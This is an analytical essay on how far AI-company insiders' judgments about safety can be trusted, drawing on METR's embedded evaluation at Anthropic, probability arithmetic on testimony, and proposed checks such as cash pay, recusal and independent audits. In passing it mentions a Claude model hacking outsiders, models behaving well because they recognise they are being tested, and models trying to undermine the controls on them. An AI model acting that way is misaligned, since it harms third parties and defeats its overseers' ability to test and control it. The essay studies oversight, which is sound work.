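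METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined score from many benchmarks, the acceleration was about 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which it called a subjective estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that how fast staff work is a different question from how fast models improve, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

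Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. If that is true, Anthropic had good safety and commercial reasons to remove it, but readers can't tell which mattered more to the company.

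Anthropic did not dispute the findings, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for the company, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it "broadly" agreed with the conclusions. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but refused to give the committee the missing parts. In early November Anthropic had warned in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended them to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and this time it did not rewrite the rule.

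Another of Calvin's examples fits motivated reasoning better. After Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that a faulty set-up was to blame and that the incidents did not show the model had bad goals. It later walked this back. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, and a faulty set-up is a much more comfortable explanation for Anthropic than a faulty model. However, a lawyer or press officer might have written the same thing without believing it.

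### Decisions that cost Anthropic money

When Calvin published his list, Amodei replied that Anthropic's costly safety decisions over the same year far outweighed it. Besides the biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies, he cited Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. He wrote that the company had wanted a stronger law than the one that passed, at a time when regulating AI was very unpopular. He also cited a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund, and a clash with the Pentagon. Worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model without restrictions, and it lost the contract. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic kept supporting export controls after OpenAI stopped.

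A company that cared only about money would not have done most of these things, though Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. Some items on the list also need qualification. The biological safeguards failed to run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Anthropic's models remained in military use, and the Future of Life Institute recounts that Amodei was asked about their possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but also that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

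The two lists mostly measure different things. Calvin's first four items all concern pace: an in-house chip team, the $500 billion in computing deals, Claude's leading role in 26% of Anthropic's AI development work, and the computing power it uses to speed up research. Amodei called them ordinary business that predated his September call for a slowdown. Hardly anything on his own list slows Anthropic's research, and export controls slow its Chinese rivals. Someone who believed her company should be both very careful and very fast would expect both lists. Amodei's record is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't count against the own-company exception.

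The delay of the next training run by at least six weeks, to January, does concern pace. Amodei said it was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Competitive pressure or a simple bias towards speed would make a delay less likely. New information seems the best explanation, because the company had just concluded that it was meeting its threshold for acceleration.

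How much the delay hurt Anthropic is uncertain. Six weeks is longer than the entire lead that CA23 expects Anthropic to have when it matters, so it looks like a real sacrifice. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If they are right, it probably won't postpone profitable capabilities by much either, in which case it can't have hurt Anthropic much.

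### Who has judged AI better so far?

Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is gloomier than most AI researchers' estimates. He would be an odd exception if working at an AI company made people complacent about AI in general. He also thinks, as METR does, that current models pose little risk. Neither opinion looks like wishful thinking. What he knows from his work may explain them, along with Anthropic's habit of recruiting people who were already worried. But his estimate is about AI in general, so it doesn't show whether he judges his employer fairly.

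Insiders have also been better than most outsiders at predicting how fast AI would improve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders came closest and were slightly too optimistic. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most people, predicted that models would score 32% on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

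The same thing happened with the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration before they saw Anthropic's data. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Anthropic's August report may have understated the acceleration, but these outsiders were much further off, and owning shares in the company can't explain their mistake. Mowshowitz finds it strange that anyone was surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying as loudly as they could that things were moving fast.

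The insiders most likely predicted well because they could see models months before anyone else. But motivated reasoning would also have made company leaders optimistic about their own products, and AI beat nearly every forecast in this period, so optimists were bound to score well whatever their reasons. Leaders can also help make their predictions come true by spending more on what they predicted. Their small remaining error was on the optimistic side, as a salesman's would be. A few years of disappointing progress would show whether company leaders can also predict a slowdown.

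Todd's scores cover what AI can do and how much money it makes, which becomes clear within months. Company leaders have no similar track record on whether their safeguards would hold against a much more capable model.

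## How much should an insider's judgment count, and what would make it more reliable?

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to believe it. An employee with $8 million in shares who says that her company is safe may well be right. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

An employee's shares in her company matter when we have only her word. If she publishes an argument that anyone can check, as Kaplan did when he objected to a limit on pretraining loss, the argument is as strong or weak as it would be from a stranger. But people inside AI companies often can't publish their best evidence, so they have to ask the public to trust their judgment. The public then needs to know whether these insiders would have said the same thing if the truth were different.

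### What one employee's word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its employees say "we are safe" 95% of the time if that is true, and 70% of the time if it is not. After hearing one of them say it, the outsider should put the chance that the company is safe at

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70), or about 58%

The statement moves the outsider only from 50% to 58%, because employees would probably have made it anyway. They say "we are not safe" 5% of the time if the company is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. Hearing that should raise the chance of danger from 50% to

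(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 86%

The same people are therefore much more informative when they speak against their own interest. But their reassurance is still some evidence of safety, though weak, so an outsider who becomes more worried on hearing it because "they would say that" is making a mistake.

How much to discount an employee's judgment also depends on the question. If she says that her team reported its test results honestly, she knows whether it did. She might say so 95% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is not, in which case her statement would raise a 50% probability to 83%. If she says that the company's safeguards would hold against a much more capable model, she may be just as likely to say so whether or not it is true, because nobody has tested this. Her statement then provides no evidence, even if she owns no shares and has no bias.

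### Critics have motives too

The same arithmetic applies to the companies' critics. If a campaigner would call a company dangerous 95% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it isn't, the warning raises a 50% chance of danger only to 58%. Praise from the same campaigner would be much more informative. CA23's remark that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways deserves extra weight because it comes in the middle of a long attack on Anthropic's strategy.

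Critics may have their own incentives, such as donors who fear AI, readers who enjoy alarming news or a reputation that rests on old predictions, though they seldom hold shares that would fall if they changed their minds. Most critics also know less than employees about what happens inside a company, so their views should carry less weight for that reason, even when they are unbiased.

Anyone can find a motive for almost any opinion in this debate, so answering the argument is usually more productive. Amodei did this in his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints. He said Calvin's comments came from "a constructive, honest place", accepted some of them and argued against others. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day.

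### Why a thousand colleagues add little

If ten employees say their company is safe, and each has reached that view independently, the outsider in the first example should become 95% confident. But if all ten rely on the same internal report, and would all be wrong if it were wrong, hearing from ten is no better than hearing from one, and the outsider should stay at 58%.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. When people's estimates are equally accurate and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

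n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, a thousand employees are worth about five independent judges, and hiring another thousand would add almost nothing. Colleagues who read the same documents, hear the same explanations from managers and passed the same interviews could easily have errors this closely related.

An outsider would learn more from a few people whose errors have different causes. If an engineer at Anthropic, an engineer at OpenAI and an academic who distrusts both companies agree about a safeguard, their agreement is much harder to attribute to shareholdings or loyalty. A company could also learn more from its own staff by asking for their private estimates before they discuss a decision or hear the chief executive's view.

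### Paying risk assessors in cash

The simplest proposal is to pay cash instead of shares to the people who judge a model's risks. It would probably be affordable. If a company had 100 such people and each received $500,000 a year in shares, paying them the same amount in cash would cost $50 million a year, a small sum for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

Deciding whom to include is harder. Executives often make the final decision about a launch, but an engineer who builds a safety test can influence that decision as much as the person who signs the report. An employee who moved from engineering to risk assessment would bring her old shares, so the company would have to help her sell them. If the share price kept rising, her former colleagues would become much richer than she did, and the best people might avoid the job.

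A company could instead pay assessors in a fund that holds shares in all the leading AI companies. They would no longer gain if their employer beat its rivals, which removes the financial reason for the own-company exception. But they would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down, so cash is better for anyone who has to judge a shared slowdown.

Paying assessors in cash would not remove the bias altogether. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, advisers who received a flat fee still favoured their own side. Salaried assessors also want to keep their jobs and their colleagues' good opinion. But I would be surprised if cash pay did any harm, and it would at least answer the most obvious objection to trusting them.

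### Keeping interested people out of the vote

Recusal means people with a stake in a decision take no part in it. A milder version lets them share what they know but not vote. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes such a rule for American heart-disease guidelines. The rule also covers panel members with ties to a competing product.

Votes on new drugs provide some evidence about whether financial ties affect judgment. In a 2006 study of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed any vote's outcome, though it would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had about a 63% chance of voting for it, compared with 52% for members without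 ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Someone with stakes in several rival companies may therefore judge one of them more fairly than someone with a stake only in that company.

At Anthropic, where nearly everyone owns shares, recusing every shareholder would leave almost nobody to decide. The company would have to give the decision to outsiders, such as the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and let employees advise them.

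### Deciding what counts before the results arrive

Motivated reasoning works partly by changing people's criteria once they can see which answer those criteria favor. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief from two applicants, a man and a woman, one streetwise and the other well educated. People valued street experience more when the man had it, and education more when he was the educated one. This bias disappeared among people who committed to their criteria before learning about the applicants.

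Researchers who can choose their measure of success after a trial will find success more often. From 2000, those running big heart-disease trials in the United States had to register in advance which result would count as success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 such trials published before 2000 had reported a significant benefit, but only 2 of 25 published later did. Better existing treatments may explain part of the fall, since they make it harder for a new one to show a benefit.

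Safety frameworks are meant to do this for AI companies, but a company can rewrite its own framework when a model approaches a limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule that would be harder to evade. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behavior, but they don't have to explain the inner workings of models that nobody in the field understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they pass. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

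This is still a proposal, and it tests only whether people understand their work. A researcher could fully understand a dangerous model. But the company would have agreed in advance to the consequence of a failed audit, so the auditors would not have to persuade it that the failure mattered. They could also check a small sample. If a careless team had made 100 contributions that nobody understood, examining a random 2% of all contributions would give the auditors an 87% chance of catching at least one.

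### Letting rivals look at each other's work

Zarkesh advised his former colleagues to meet people from competing companies, but meetings may not settle the deeper disagreements. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for several weeks of discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

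But judging whether a rival runs its safety tests honestly is much easier than predicting what AI will do by 2100, and a visitor could learn a good deal about the rival's testing in a month. A small change of opinion might be enough to remove the case for racing, as it was in the earlier example of two companies.

Rivals also have an interest in finding each other's faults, so praising each other goes against their interest. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's researchers concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, though they were more worried about people misusing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In-group trust can't easily explain the favorable finding about o3 and o4-mini. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models too, but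 *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this is unlikely because competition is so fierce.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky regularly opened meetings by disclosing that he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is honest and lets listeners discount what they hear, but they have to guess by how much, and the disclosure may also change what the speaker says.

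In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore used jars of coins to test what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates suggested values about $4 higher when they had to disclose that incentive than when it stayed secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up the difference, so disclosure left them with worse estimates and less money.

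Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. An employee who says "I own shares, but I really think we are the careful ones" might likewise feel that she has done her duty and need not examine her opinion further.

In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that having to disclose a conflict of interest also made advisers more likely to refuse it when they had the choice. Disclosure would therefore probably be most useful for assessors who can still sell their shares or decline a job, and least useful for employees whose shares are locked up. Listeners also need another source to compare with. The estimators saw the jar only from a distance, which put them in much the same position as a member of the public who wonders whether an unreleased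 model is safe.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators do

Embedded evaluators are supposed to be that other source. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company is using it, and it may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything its models do, which no test of the model alone can show.

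On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of its August risk report, but Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto this team's conclusions.

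Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement closest in size to METR's, under which Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
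| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say |

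OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower still. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities, and will probably also test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they don't meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

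The limit on publishing what employees say could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can only report the refusal and how it limits its conclusions, and readers would not know whether the missing fact was trivial or alarming. The engineer also has reason to keep quiet, because California's whistleblower law doesn't cover what she tells an outside evaluator.

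OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, which is reasonable if they have found a security hole that it needs time to fix. A long delay would be a problem if the model were released before the assessment. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of October's research at Anthropic, so any delay was short.

Anthropic's redaction terms have turned out to be less generous than they look. METR reports that, for that assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public and used this right heavily. METR could state its main conclusions and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important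 to its conclusions.

After heavy redaction, readers have to trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That can still be a large improvement. If METR would call a risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 30% of the time when it is not, its statement raises the probability that the risk is low from 50% to 75%, compared with 58% for the employee in the first example. But the improvement depends on how independent METR is.

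### Who can afford to displease the company?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can stop working with METR. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. METR had about 35 employees in September. Six evaluators at Anthropic amount to about one for every 880 Anthropic employees.

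METR is more careful about money than this criticism might suggest. According to METR, it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier ones. But it does use large amounts of free computing, which AI companies provide as tokens. Gyges points out that the tokens are worth money, and traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to a charity whose main donors invested in Anthropic. The tokens seem the more serious conflict, because the companies can stop supplying them at any time, whereas such distant donors would find it hard to influence a particular report.

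The most valuable thing a company gives an evaluator is access to its models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator that lost the trust of Anthropic and OpenAI could still test their public products, but not the internal models that worry people most.

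Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies. One person on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's disclosures, beside a checklist from AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations. The checklist was marked "no" for whether any evaluator was working for the company at the same time. Bak-Coleman complains that the question doesn't cover past jobs or pending offers, and contrasts it with the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors about the previous 48 months. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can take a job with a bank they supervised. OpenAI's agreements mention "cool off periods", which could serve the same purpose if they are long enough.

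People often move in the other direction too, and they bring expertise as well as loyalty. Joe Benton, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon's account, now works at METR. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests that ties to both companies might be less of a problem than a tie to one.

METR's critics disagree about which way it is biased. Curi reports that some people distrust it for its links to effective altruism, which might lead it to exaggerate the danger from AI, while Gyges thinks it is too friendly to Anthropic. Both could be right, because an evaluator who shared the outlook of Anthropic's staff might fear AI in general but trust Anthropic to build it, as the own-company exception requires.

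So far METR's record at Anthropic is reassuring. In May METR criticised the company's argument about automated research, and in October Anthropic gave it more access. Expelling METR would also embarrass Anthropic, which announced the arrangement publicly. But METR has not yet told Anthropic to stop a training run or cancel a profitable launch, so nobody knows how the company would respond if it did.

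An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests what might make evaluators more independent. Factories there had to hire their own auditors, who often reported that emissions were just under the legal limit when they were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year it also paid them for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

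The experiment introduced the changes together, so it does not show which mattered most. AI companies could copy some of them now, by paying into a common fund that covers computing costs and letting a second evaluator check part of the first one's work. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the expertise and each company would have to give access to an evaluator it had not chosen. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that the companies' openness was good but rested "only" on their goodwill. In Gujarat, a factory that disliked its new auditor could not simply choose another, because the state required the audit.
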